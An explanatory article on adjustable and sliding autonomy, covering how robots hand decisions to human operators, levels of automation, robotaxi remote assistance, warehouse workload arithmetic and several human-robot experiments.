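# Adjustable and sliding autonomy: deciding when a robot hands a decision to a human

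## What it means for a robot to hand a decision to a person

Adjustable autonomy lets the share of decisions a robot makes by itself change while it works. Many machines have an automatic mode that someone switches on or off for the whole job. A robot with adjustable autonomy can instead work alone for an hour, pass one awkward decision to a person, and carry on by itself once it has the answer. Engineers have designed such schemes for Mars rovers, life-support systems and, more recently, driverless taxis.

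One reason to have a robot hand some decisions to a person is that its control system is then simpler to build. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a rover on a crewed mission. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and come back, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover for long. An astronaut on Mars could steer it, but crew time is scarce and most of the ground is dull and safe. Full autonomy doesn't solve the problem either. The rover will reach places that are treacherous or worth a closer look, and software able to cope with all of them would take a lot of development time and computing power for situations that hardly ever arise. Dorais and colleagues therefore aim to "maximize the capability but minimize the necessity of human interaction".

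Dorais and colleagues list four ways a rover can be more autonomous. It can carry out more complex commands, such as "find evidence of stratification in a rock" instead of "go straight 10 meters". It can also run more of its own subsystems, be allowed to override a command that would damage it, or work alone for a year instead of a day. These can vary separately. For example, an astronaut might take over the camera and leave the driving to the rover.

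### Who may start a transfer

Researchers don't use the terms for changing a robot's level of autonomy consistently. Dorais and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" broadly, allowing the user, another system or the robot itself to adjust the level, and many authors use "sliding autonomy" and "variable autonomy" for much the same thing. Others choose the term according to who makes the change. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) uses "variable autonomy" as the umbrella term, and reserves "adjustable" for systems in which only the human can change the level and "sliding" for those in which the machine does. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) makes the same distinction with "adaptable" for the human's choice and "adaptive" for the machine's. The broad sense of adjustable autonomy is more convenient for a designer because it leaves open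 who may start a transfer until there is a reason to decide.

In a human-gated scheme, the person decides when to step in; in a robot-gated scheme, the robot decides; and in a mixed-initiative scheme, either can start a transfer. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes an example with two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the operator drives a mobile robot with a joystick. At the higher level, the operator clicks on a map and the robot plans and drives the route. In the human-gated version, only the operator can switch levels, by pressing a joystick button at any moment. In the mixed-initiative version, the robot can switch levels too.

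When the person makes every change in autonomy level, choosing the level adds to their work, which *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* describes as a standing criticism of adaptable systems. The machine can make the change instead, but the same review lists how to set the threshold for doing so among its open issues.

### Trading control, sharing it, and answering a question

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) distinguishes two ways a person and a computer can work together. Under traded control, one party at a time is responsible for a function, and responsibility passes back and forth. For example, airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, often give both to the automation during cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Under shared control, both parties work on the same function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system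 adds a little torque to the steering while the driver steers. Inagaki also counts it as sharing when the driver steers and the car holds the speed, since each does part of a single job.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) treats shared control as one of the levels of autonomy a robot may move between. At that level, the robot's only initiative is to blend its navigation commands with the operator's or to step in to prevent a collision.

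Handing over a decision is a form of trading control, and it can happen in two ways. The person may answer a question, such as whether an object is one box or whether the left lane is open, while the robot goes on controlling its own motion. Or the person may take the controls and send the motion commands. Taking the controls requires a far better communication link and a far better grasp of the scene, because a late or mistaken command moves the machine directly. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, point out that a robot getting control back also lacks information about what the person has changed and which parts of the task are already done.

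### From levels of automation to sliding scales

The idea of a movable boundary between human and machine is older than its name. Inagaki traces it to a project for the US Air Force on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, begun at the University of Illinois in 1974. The investigators found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. This led them to doubt the usual practice of permanently giving each task to whichever party did it better, since many tasks suited either.

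*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed the scale of levels of automation that most later writers cite. It reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms for the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at MIT. The short version of the scale that Inagaki reprints, from a 1992 work by Sheridan, is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
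|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
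| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For a robot that consults people, the most relevant levels are roughly 4 to 6. Inagaki places the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS at level 4. It tells the pilots to climb, and they are expected to start within five seconds, but it cannot move the aircraft itself. If the person doesn't respond, a system at level 5 does not act, while one at level 6 goes ahead.

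According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan adds that critics faulted the scale for giving designers no guidance, which the original report was never meant to provide. A scale of this kind also doesn't specify when to move from one level to another.

Research on adjusting a robot's level of autonomy gathered pace at NASA in the late 1990s. Jiang and Arkin (2015) credit Kortenkamp and colleagues with bringing the term "mixed initiative" into work on human-robot teams in 1997. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost (1999) gave a practical motive for the research. Space operations had fewer staff and more capable automation, and the remaining staff needed a workable way to deal with it.

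Researchers on multi-agent systems, meaning groups of programs that act for different people or parts of a task, faced the same problem in an office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that served a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each member had a software agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. The agent was often uncertain where its user was or what the user intended. The user knew, but would not put up with constant questions. Scerri and colleagues consider "whether and when" to transfer a decision the central problem of the field, because a transfer can improve the decision but also interrupts someone who may not reply at all. Their own remedy was to plan several transfers in advance.

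Around the same time, Fong (2002) argued that robots should be able to drive the interaction and draw on human advice instead of waiting for commands. Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco's sliding-scale autonomy, from 2005, used the word "sliding" more literally. It blended the operator's inputs with the robot's own, so that the robot could operate at settings between its fixed modes. This is shared control with an adjustable mix. "Sliding" can therefore refer to changing how much of each steering command comes from the person, or how often the robot asks for input.

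### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis are the most visible current example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a request for information, a remote assistant replies, and the driving system can use or reject the reply. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a report in the Swedish electronics publication Elektroniktidningen, mentions requests to check whether the cabin is clean and to judge whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle. A typical exchange lasts a few seconds, and in the great majority of cases the car resolves the situation before the assistant replies.

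So a Waymo car is robot-gated for these exchanges, and it sends the person a question while keeping the controls. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports a narrow exception, based on the company's own account, in which a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Elektroniktidningen reports that Waymo has never used remote driving outside training.

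In a letter quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla told US senator Edward Markey that its remote operators may take direct control only after every other kind of intervention has failed, and at no more than ten miles per hour. The speed limit makes sense because network delays slow the operator's reactions and cameras give an incomplete view of the street.

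There is no public figure for how often robots get remote help from people. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked seven companies 14 questions, and all seven declined to say how often they use remote help. Waymo and Tesla both called that information commercially sensitive. It is also what an outsider would most want to know, because without it, it is hard to judge whether a robot asks for help too often or too rarely.

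### Neglect, overload and a warehouse with 20 robots

A scheme for handing over decisions can ask people too little or too much. Asking too little leads to neglect: nobody attends to a robot in trouble, or a person becomes inattentive because so few questions arrive. People worried about such inattention well before robotaxis. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation had left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Asking too much leads to overload, with more requests than the available people can answer in time and with care. Software assistants face both dangers. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that an assistant built on a language model loses its usefulness if it keeps asking for confirmation, and risks violating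 its user's expectations if it acts too independently.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 20 robots each make 60 picks an hour, where a pick means lifting an item out of a bin. One remote operator oversees all of them and takes 30 seconds to answer a question. A robot that is unsure about a bin sets it aside and moves on to the next one while it waits for the operator's answer.

Each pick in this example is a decision point, a place in the task where a person may or must decide before the robot continues with that item. Granularity is the amount of work between two decision points, which here is one pick but could be a whole order. Before each pick, the robot estimates the chance that the pick will fail. This estimate is the trigger, the measured quantity that prompts a request, and the threshold is the value at which the robot asks instead of acting. The fallback state is the condition that holds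 when no answer comes, which here means the bin is set aside. An intervention is any correction or takeover by the operator, whether or not the robot asked for it.

Together, the 20 robots make 1,200 picks an hour. An operator who never pauses can answer 120 questions in that time, so the robots can send at most one question for every ten picks.

| Share of picks that prompt a question | Questions per hour | Operator's work per hour |
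|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 6 minutes |
| 4% | 48 | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 120 | 60 minutes |
| 14% | 168 | 84 minutes |

Suppose the robots ask the operator about any pick with at least a 20% chance of failure, and that on ordinary stock only one pick in a hundred reaches this threshold. The operator then has six minutes of work an hour and little to hold their attention. Suppose another 100 picks an hour each carry a risk of about 15%. The robots attempt all of these without asking, and if the estimates are right, about 15 fail each hour with nobody watching. Lowering the threshold to 10% would send those 100 picks to the operator, but it would also raise the load to 112 questions an hour, which would take 56 minutes to answer. That is barely under the ceiling and leaves no slack for a slow answer or a burst of requests.

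Suppose that on Tuesday the threshold is back at 20%, the setting that left the operator idle on Monday, and a delivery arrives in unfamiliar shrink-wrap, so that 14 picks in a hundred reach the threshold. The robots now send 168 questions an hour to an operator who can answer 120. The robots keep moving, which hides the problem for a while, but the pile of set-aside bins grows by 48 an hour. After an eight-hour shift it holds 384 bins. If the operator takes them in order, a new question waits more than three hours for its answer, and until then its bin gets no more attention than if the robot had never asked.

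## Listing the decisions and settling who may move them

In the warehouse example so far, the robot could pass only one decision to the operator, which was whether to attempt a risky pick. A picking robot makes several other decisions on every order, and a designer needs to list them before choosing any threshold. The operator can help with some, can't help with others, and should perhaps always make one or two.

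The designer goes through the task in order and lists each point at which the robot could do more than one thing. For each one, the designer notes who can make the decision, who can observe its result, and what information the other party would need to take it over. The designer chooses separately how large each decision should be. For the warehouse, the list might look like this.

| Decision | Who is able to make it | Who can observe the result | What the other party needs |
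|---|---|---|---|
| Which item is the ordered one? | Robot, if the label faces the camera; otherwise the operator | The packer who scans it later | Operator: a sharp picture and the order |
| Is this one box or two wrapped together? | Robot on ordinary stock; operator on unfamiliar wrapping | Robot, from the weight after lifting | Operator: a picture. Robot: an outline of one box |
| Where to grip? | Robot; operator only roughly | Robot, from the suction pressure | Operator: depth, which a flat picture lacks |
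| Is the item too damaged to ship? | Operator | The customer, days later | Operator: a close-up picture |
| Stop for a hand in the bin? | Robot | Robot | Nothing would help; the operator is too slow |
| Which set-aside bin comes first? | Operator or scheduling software | The shift manager, from late orders | Either: the list of deadlines |

Four of these six decisions can move between the robot and the operator. Stopping for a hand stays with the robot because it has to happen in a fraction of a second. Judging damage stays with the operator, at least until someone has shown that software can do it.

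The notes also affect what the robot should ask. When the unfamiliar shrink-wrap arrived on Tuesday, asking the operator whether the wrapping held one box or two would have been more useful than asking where to grip each box. A person can often tell from a picture how many boxes there are, and the robot can then work out the grip itself. The robot measures depth and the operator sees only a flat picture, so an operator who spent 30 seconds choosing a grip would probably choose a worse one than the robot would.

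The column on results matters because only the robot weighs the item. If an operator answers "one box" and the robot lifts two, the operator won't find out unless the robot sends the weight back, and may repeat the mistake all shift.

### Four functions inside one decision

A person can take over part of a decision and leave the rest to the robot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be fully manual, fully automatic, or anywhere in between.

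For the wrapped boxes, the robot could take the picture, the operator could judge how many boxes it shows, and the robot could choose a grip and lift. For damaged goods, the robot could take the picture, software could highlight possible dents, the operator could decide whether to ship, and the robot could move the item. The operator helps with a pick in both cases, but interprets the picture in the first and makes the shipping decision in the second. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels deal mostly with deciding and acting, so they would not distinguish an operator who studies the raw picture from one who studies the highlights.

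That difference matters because, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who sees dents highlighted may work faster but may also stop looking at the rest of the box. Under the framework, designers therefore judge each choice largely by its effect on the person's performance, including workload and understanding of the situation.

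### The objection to levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, argues strongly against assigning one level of autonomy to a whole robot. The board's task force reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy funded by the Department of Defense and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". In its view, they direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also suggest that a vehicle can work at one level for an entire mission, when a mission contains many functions, several of them running at once, and each may need a different division of work between person and computer. Within a single minute, the warehouse robot could be at level 10 for stopping, level 5 for wrapped boxes and roughly level 1 for damage.

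Giving each decision its own level could answer that objection. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object more fundamentally that levels don't sufficiently account for how team members depend on each other. They propose coactive design, a method that starts from those dependencies. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, separate hard dependencies, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft ones, where help would make the work faster or more reliable. They also point out that accepting help creates new needs. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way must be able to tell the dog where to go.

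The same happens in the warehouse. When the operator is the one judging the wrapped boxes, the robot needs the operator's answer, the operator needs a picture that the robot took before moving on, and both need the bin to stay as it was. "Level 5" covers the operator's approval but not the picture or the state of the bin.

The analysis table in coactive design is a more thorough version of the list above. It breaks the task into subtasks and records the knowledge, skills and other capacities each one requires. It then uses colours to rate how well each possible performer can do the subtask and what the others could add. Yellow for a performer means less than perfect reliability. Yellow for a supporter means its help would improve reliability, and red means it cannot help. In the warehouse, the robot would be yellow for judging wrapped boxes and the operator yellow as its supporter, so asking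 the operator is worth considering. For gripping, the robot might also be yellow, but the operator would be close to red, so asking would waste time.

Johnson and colleagues then have the designer work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. They aim for enough of each, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

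### What levels are still good for

Levels remain useful for specifying modes. The Defense Science Board acknowledges that Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at a given time. It criticizes people who used them as a roadmap for developing ever more autonomous machines.

A designer needs such a vocabulary after listing the decisions. The dependency analysis may show that the operator can help with wrapped boxes, but not what the robot does if nobody answers. Writing "level 5" or "level 6" beside the decision specifies whether the robot waits or lifts anyway. Programmers can implement that rule, and a display can show it to the operator.

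It is less clear that a level can predict how well people will perform. In an exchange with Kaber about the evidence for such predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. So it seems reasonable to use a level to record what the robot will do, though it is weak evidence of what the operator will do.

### What each kind of initiative assumes about attention

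Each decision that can move also needs a rule about who may move it. Under human initiative, the operator has to notice the trouble. In the warehouse, each of the 20 robots makes one pick a minute. An operator who watches each robot in turn for three seconds takes a minute to check all 20, sees a twentieth of the picking, and has no time left to answer anything. Human initiative makes more sense with one robot, or for slow decisions such as which set-aside bin comes first.

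Under robot initiative, the operator does not have to watch the robot. This relies on the robot detecting its own problems and on the operator being able to interrupt other work to deal with them. If the robot is confidently wrong about a box, it sends no request, and the operator has no way to step in under this rule.

With mixed initiative, each party can catch what the other misses. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* adds that the robot can still change its level of autonomy if the communication link fails or the operator becomes incapacitated. But both may act at the same time, so the design needs a rule for who prevails.

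When both parties send motion commands, a design can avoid picking a winner by blending the two, as in the shared control described earlier. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula:

u_final = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_AI

where α is the robot's share of the command, from 0 to 1. If the person commands 0.4 metres per second, the robot commands a stop, and α is 0.25, the machine moves at 0.3 metres per second.

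Blending works for speeds and forces, but it does not help when one party answers "one box" and the other "two", and it can be dangerous when one party steers left around a pillar and the other steers right. In those cases one party's choice has to take priority, and which party that is can vary by decision. In the warehouse, a stop from either party could override any command to move. The operator's answer about a wrapped box could override the robot's estimate until the lift begins, after which the robot would finish the movement.

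Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems that often override users without clear justification frustrate them and erode their trust.

### Two tests of a mixed-initiative switcher

Manolis Chiou, Nick Hawes and Rustam Stolkin ran into this problem when they tested a mixed-initiative switcher on a small wheeled robot, as they report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. The robot had the two levels of autonomy described earlier, joypad driving and map clicking. Both the operator, using a button, and the switcher could change the level, and each could override the other, so the most recent change took effect.

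The switcher measured the robot's progress towards its destination. A planning program with an idealised view of the surroundings continually calculated how fast the robot should be moving along the best path. The switcher calculated the error between this speed and the robot's actual speed, then smoothed it by giving each new reading a weight of 6%, so that a brief hesitation would not trigger a switch. If the smoothed error rose above roughly 0.07 metres per second, the switcher changed to the other level, unless the robot was reversing, which probably meant that someone was backing it out of a corner. The error could not exceed 0.1 metres per second, so a robot that stopped dead would cross the threshold after about 20 readings.

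The researchers derived these settings by replaying recorded drives from an earlier experiment and choosing those that best matched when operators had switched level. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) describes that experiment, in which only the operator could change level. Of its 24 participants, 23 produced usable data.

For the first test of the switcher, 16 of those participants returned to the same simulated maze, which measured 11 by 13.5 metres, and drove the robot to the far end and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner. In another, the operator had to say whether the two objects on each of ten cards were identical, with instructions to prioritise this task over driving. Each participant drove once with mixed initiative and once with robot initiative, where only the switcher could change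 the autonomy level. The researchers compared the results with the same people's earlier drives under human initiative.

The second test used a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part in the previous experiment, searched for hazard signs and for stuffed animals standing in for disaster victims. After each search area, they marked their finds on a floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed an office entrance, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. Each volunteer drove the robot in three modes (joypad alone, human initiative and mixed initiative), in an order that varied from person to person.

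| Test and who could change the level | Mean time (seconds) | Workload score (higher is harder) | Changes of level per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation: operator or switcher | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the switcher |
| Simulation: switcher only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: nobody, joypad only | 366.3 | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot: operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
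| Real robot: operator or switcher | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the switcher |

In the simulation, participants completed the drive about 44 seconds faster with mixed initiative than with human initiative. They also finished the cards sooner and found the work easier, while collisions did not differ significantly. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from practice, because every participant had done the human-initiative drive first, seven months earlier. The switcher also had an advantage because its settings came from drives in the same maze.

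Mixed initiative's advantage over human initiative did not reappear with the real robot. Human initiative was significantly faster than the joypad alone, by about 38 seconds. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, but a test with only 12 people could have missed a real difference in either direction.

The researchers' main explanation is a conflict for control. When some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly past the box, the switcher detected a lack of progress towards the destination and switched to autonomous driving. The operators hadn't finished, so they pressed the button to take control back. The switcher waited a couple of seconds after each change before it could act again, which was too short to prevent the conflict. The operators' own changes of level rose from 9.1 per drive under human initiative to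 about 11.7 under mixed initiative, which fits this explanation. Many participants said they generally trusted the switcher but felt unable to drive freely, and some considered it redundant because the button was easy enough to use.

Drives in which the switcher intervened more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. The experiment doesn't show whether the conflict slowed people down or the switcher stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

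The design assumed that the operator would be willing to give up control and that whoever received it could correct the problem. Both assumptions failed when the operator's goal differed from the one in the software. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin suggest having the switcher infer the operator's intention, explain the reason for a proposed change of level, and negotiate the change, so that an operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre. A decision list for this robot would have needed a row for "where to go next", because the operator could change the destination by driving somewhere else and the switcher could not detect the change.

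## Choosing how often and at what level a person decides

A list of decisions doesn't specify how much work the robot should do between them. The warehouse operator could approve every gripper movement, or one plan for the whole shift. This choice affects how often the operator has to stop and look, and what the operator can notice.

### Five sizes of decision

For the warehouse, five levels might look like this, with illustrative times. Whether the person answers a question or takes the controls is a separate choice at any level.

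| Level | Example | What the person can judge | Time needed | Errors likely to pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Move the gripper 2 cm left | Visible position and obstacles | Constant attention | Tilt, depth and force; a good grip on the wrong item |
| Skill | Pick up this box | Whether the action suits the item | 10 to 30 seconds | A slip during the lift; sound picks in a bad order |
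| Subgoal | Empty this bin next | Whether the result is wanted and complete | About a minute | Damage along the way |
| Whole plan | Fill these 40 orders in this sequence | Priorities, omissions and conflicts | Several minutes | A wrong stock count behind a sensible step; changes after approval |
| Mission | Ship everything due by six o'clock | Goals and limits | A few minutes per shift | Almost any error in the work, until an order is late |

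People are often worse than the robot at controlling motion, so having a person decide everything at that level may not be safest. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, measured the difference by dividing the drilling of a hole in a concrete plate into five stages. Ten novices with virtual-reality headsets took over more and more of the stages, and the robot did the rest. Each row below covers 100 attempts.

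| Stages the person did | Success | Tilt of the hole | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.8° | 15.0 s |
| Choosing the spot | 92% | 2.5° | 18.3 s |
| The above and approaching it | 88% | 3.0° | 21.7 s |
| The above and aligning the drill | 72% | 12.2° | 32.4 s |
| The above and drilling | 58% | 14.5° | 58.5 s |
| All five, including withdrawing the drill | 53% | 15.0° | 92.5 s |

Most of the tilt appeared when the person took over alignment. In a separate comparison, the same novices did three of the five stages, as in the 72% row, but they chose the spot, approached it and withdrew the drill, while the robot handled alignment. The tilt was 2.2° and the success rate 82%, so which stages the person does seems to matter more than how many. The novices also had more freedom to recover from mistakes in this comparison, which may explain part of the difference in success.

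The robot's advantage depended on a clear view of a familiar target. When Chen and colleagues covered three quarters of the target area, the fully automatic robot succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 73% when the person chose the spot and the robot aligned the drill. The person could reinterpret the scene, correct the target and try again. In this task, the person was most useful for deciding where to drill, and the robot for holding the drill straight.

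### Handing over part of a subtask

A designer can also divide a single subtask between the person and the robot. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes how three robots at Carnegie Mellon University built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a mobile robot with an arm inserted the beams. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so they would roll away unless the crane held them.

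Nearly every task in the robots' software had an action part, which moved the hardware, and a monitoring part, which detected failure or completion. A remote operator could handle either part while the software handled the other. For example, the software sometimes couldn't tell whether a beam was fully in its connector, because the gap between them was about as small as the error in the camera measurements. The operator could judge that from the video while the robot continued inserting the beam.

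When the camera robot lost sight of one of the bar-code markers it used to locate objects, the operator took over the action part of the task, which was aiming the camera. The software could only search in a blind grid pattern, whereas a person had some idea where to look. The software reported when it had recognised the marker, because the operator could not easily tell this from the picture. The software also kept control of the robot's wheels.

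The other robots kept working during a handover. If the operator lowered the crane onto a connector, the camera robot checked the crane's position, and the arm moved in once the connector was secure. The team stayed coordinated as long as the operator roughly followed the plan, but lost its coordination if the operator did extra jobs or undid earlier work.

The software asked for help with a subtask whenever it calculated that the work would finish sooner if the operator made the next attempt. It estimated the time for a robot attempt as

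E_robot = p × t_success + (1 − p) × (t_failure + E_next)

where p is the robot's chance of success, t_success and t_failure are the average lengths of successful and failed attempts, and E_next is the expected time to finish after a failure, using whichever party is then faster.

Suppose the operator always needs 90 seconds. The robot has an 80% chance of success, and takes 60 seconds when it succeeds and 100 when it fails. Its expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (100 + 90) = 86 seconds, which is less than the operator's 90, so it makes the attempt. Sellner and colleagues found that one failure tended to predict another, so they made the estimates depend on the failures so far. If the first failure lowers the robot's chance to 50%, the expected time for a second attempt is 125 seconds, so the robot asks for help. The calculation did not account for whether the operator was already busy with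 another request.

### What the assembly experiment measured

Sellner and colleagues compared four modes. In one, the robots worked alone, and in another, the operator controlled everything. In the robot-gated mode, the operator did an unrelated task with the screen off until the robots asked for help. In the mixed-initiative mode, the operator watched throughout and could also step in without being asked. Two operators each made 48 attempts at one side of the square across the three modes that involved a person, and the robots made 24 attempts alone.

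Driving everything by hand took 729 to 911 seconds per side, compared with 437 to 492 seconds in the other modes. But it was the most reliable mode, with an average success rate of 96%, compared with 75% for the robots alone. The success rates of the two mixed modes generally fell in between. On a standard questionnaire, the operators rated the workload about twice as high for manual driving as for the mixed modes.

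If robots complete each side of the square 75% of the time and nobody checks until the whole square should be finished, the robots alone would complete it only about 32% of the time, assuming the four sides succeed or fail independently. At 96% per side, they would complete it about 85% of the time.

These results come from only two operators, both members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use outsiders, but novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. The times and workload scores also exclude failed runs, which probably makes the less reliable modes look faster than they were.

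The two operators also differed. For one, the robot-gated mode was no more reliable than the robots alone, and the researchers point out that robots can only ask about failures they detect. The other found this mode frustrating, possibly because the software sends more work to a skilled operator, who then has to keep interrupting another task. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later overview of the project's experiments by Simmons, Singh and colleagues, reported a much lower workload for operators who only answered requests. That result is hard to generalise because these two operators differed.

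More human involvement improved reliability with Carnegie Mellon's assembly robots but reduced it in the drilling experiment. Operator skill probably explains much of the difference, since project members drove the assembly robots and novices drove the drilling robot. The drilling robot also had well-calibrated targets, while the assembly robots had loose connectors and noisy measurements. A designer therefore can't assume that a lower level of control will be more reliable without testing it with the actual operators and robot.

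### The time it takes to get oriented

A person has to understand what has happened before making a decision. Sellner and colleagues tested this understanding with 32 people, who played a video game between trials. In each trial, each participant viewed a docking attempt, as a still picture or a replay of up to 20 seconds, and chose which of seven errors had prompted the request.

People answered fastest with five to ten seconds of replay. They took longer with a still picture, even though the measured time included watching the replay. They were most accurate with twenty seconds of replay. Extra camera views also improved accuracy but slowed people down. Adding a simple drawing of the beam and connector did not slow them significantly.

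A person who spends two seconds choosing an answer may have spent much longer getting oriented. Splitting a task into many small decisions means the person has to get oriented again for each one, unless the decisions come so close together that the person still remembers the scene.

### Guiding a plan by setting its limits

The Carnegie Mellon operators could not easily help at a higher level because, according to Simmons and colleagues, they could intervene only by taking complete control of a robot. The team planned to let operators change part of a task, such as which connector to use, or reorder the plan, and then quickly return control.

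Lin and Goodrich (2015) tested higher-level guidance of this kind for drones searching for missing people in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*. In a simulation, 26 students planned 60-minute flights using a map of where the person was likely to be. They used three methods: flying the route with arrow keys, joining ready-made patterns such as spirals, and setting limits for a planning program. With the planning program, a student could choose where a stretch of the flight should end and used a slider to set how many minutes it should take, and the proposed path changed immediately. The program worked out the route within each stretch, and the student approved it.

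The researchers scored each plan by the probability of finding the person, as a percentage of the best plan any student made for that map.

| Planning method | Mean score | Workload score (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow keys | 59.4% | 61.5 |
| Ready-made patterns | 72.8% | 49.2 |
| End points and time limits | 94.6% | 48.9 |

With end points and time limits, students spent just under four minutes on average planning an hour's flight. The program alone scored 96% on the simpler map and 78% on the harder one, where vegetation made a person hard to spot in some areas. Of the 26 students, 23 improved on the program's score on the simpler map and 24 did so on the harder one.

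They needed very little input to do so. Lin and Goodrich calculated that the program could score about 99% on both maps with a single end point, if the best of three tries counted. Most students gave more than one input, but few scored higher. Some of the students' input also made up for the flaws of a fast but imperfect program. A slower program with no human input beat 19 of the 26 students on the harder map.

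The students were worse at judging the finished plans. All of them produced better paths with end points and time limits than with patterns, but seven said in the final survey that patterns had produced the best paths, and 18 preferred the pattern method overall. Only the pattern method had an undo function. Some students were also surprised when the program spent most of a stretch away from the area where they had put the end point, and they used the slider to force it back, although the program had often found a more efficient path. A person at this level can say which areas matter, but their approval of a path is weak evidence that it is good.

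### Moving between levels during a mission

A scheme can involve the person at more than one level. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one operator supervises a team of walking and wheeled robots at three levels.

At the mission level, the operator adds, removes or prioritises points of interest on a shared map. Each point combines a place with a job, such as exploring the area or measuring a rock, and the robots choose among the points themselves. At the task level, the operator directs a single robot, for example by sending it to a new position or disabling one of its actions. At the driver level, the operator steers the robot or its arm directly. This gives the operator the most control but requires continuous input, and the robot does no tasks of its own while being steered.

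The robots work at the mission level whenever they can, but some jobs include a decision point where they wait for a person. Scout robots can detect rocks but can't determine from their camera images whether a rock is scientifically interesting, so a person decides. When a robot with instruments reaches the rock, it sends a picture. A geologist marks the spot to measure, and the operator then adjusts the arm so it can reach that spot safely. Neither person needs the other's knowledge of geology or the arm's joints.

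Oberacker and colleagues tested MOSAIC in a field experiment that simulated prospecting on the Moon, with five robots and one operator. The team completed 82.3% of its tasks even though one robot failed completely. The autonomy ratio was 86%, and the operator's workload was 78.2%. An operator can be busy even when the robots are highly autonomous. If each of five robots needs a person 14% of the time, together they take up 70% of one person's time.

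### How far apart to space reviews

Once the designer has chosen a level, a simple formula gives a first estimate of how often a person should review the work. Suppose a warehouse robot stacks boxes on pallets and an operator reviews the stack every T minutes. Occasionally the robot places a box crookedly and has to redo everything it has stacked since.

If each review takes r minutes, reviewing costs r/T minutes per minute of work. Errors arise at a rate of e per minute. An error is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, so on average it spoils half the interval, or T/2 minutes of work. The total cost per minute is therefore

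C = r/T + eT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its slope, −r/T² + e/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2r/e)

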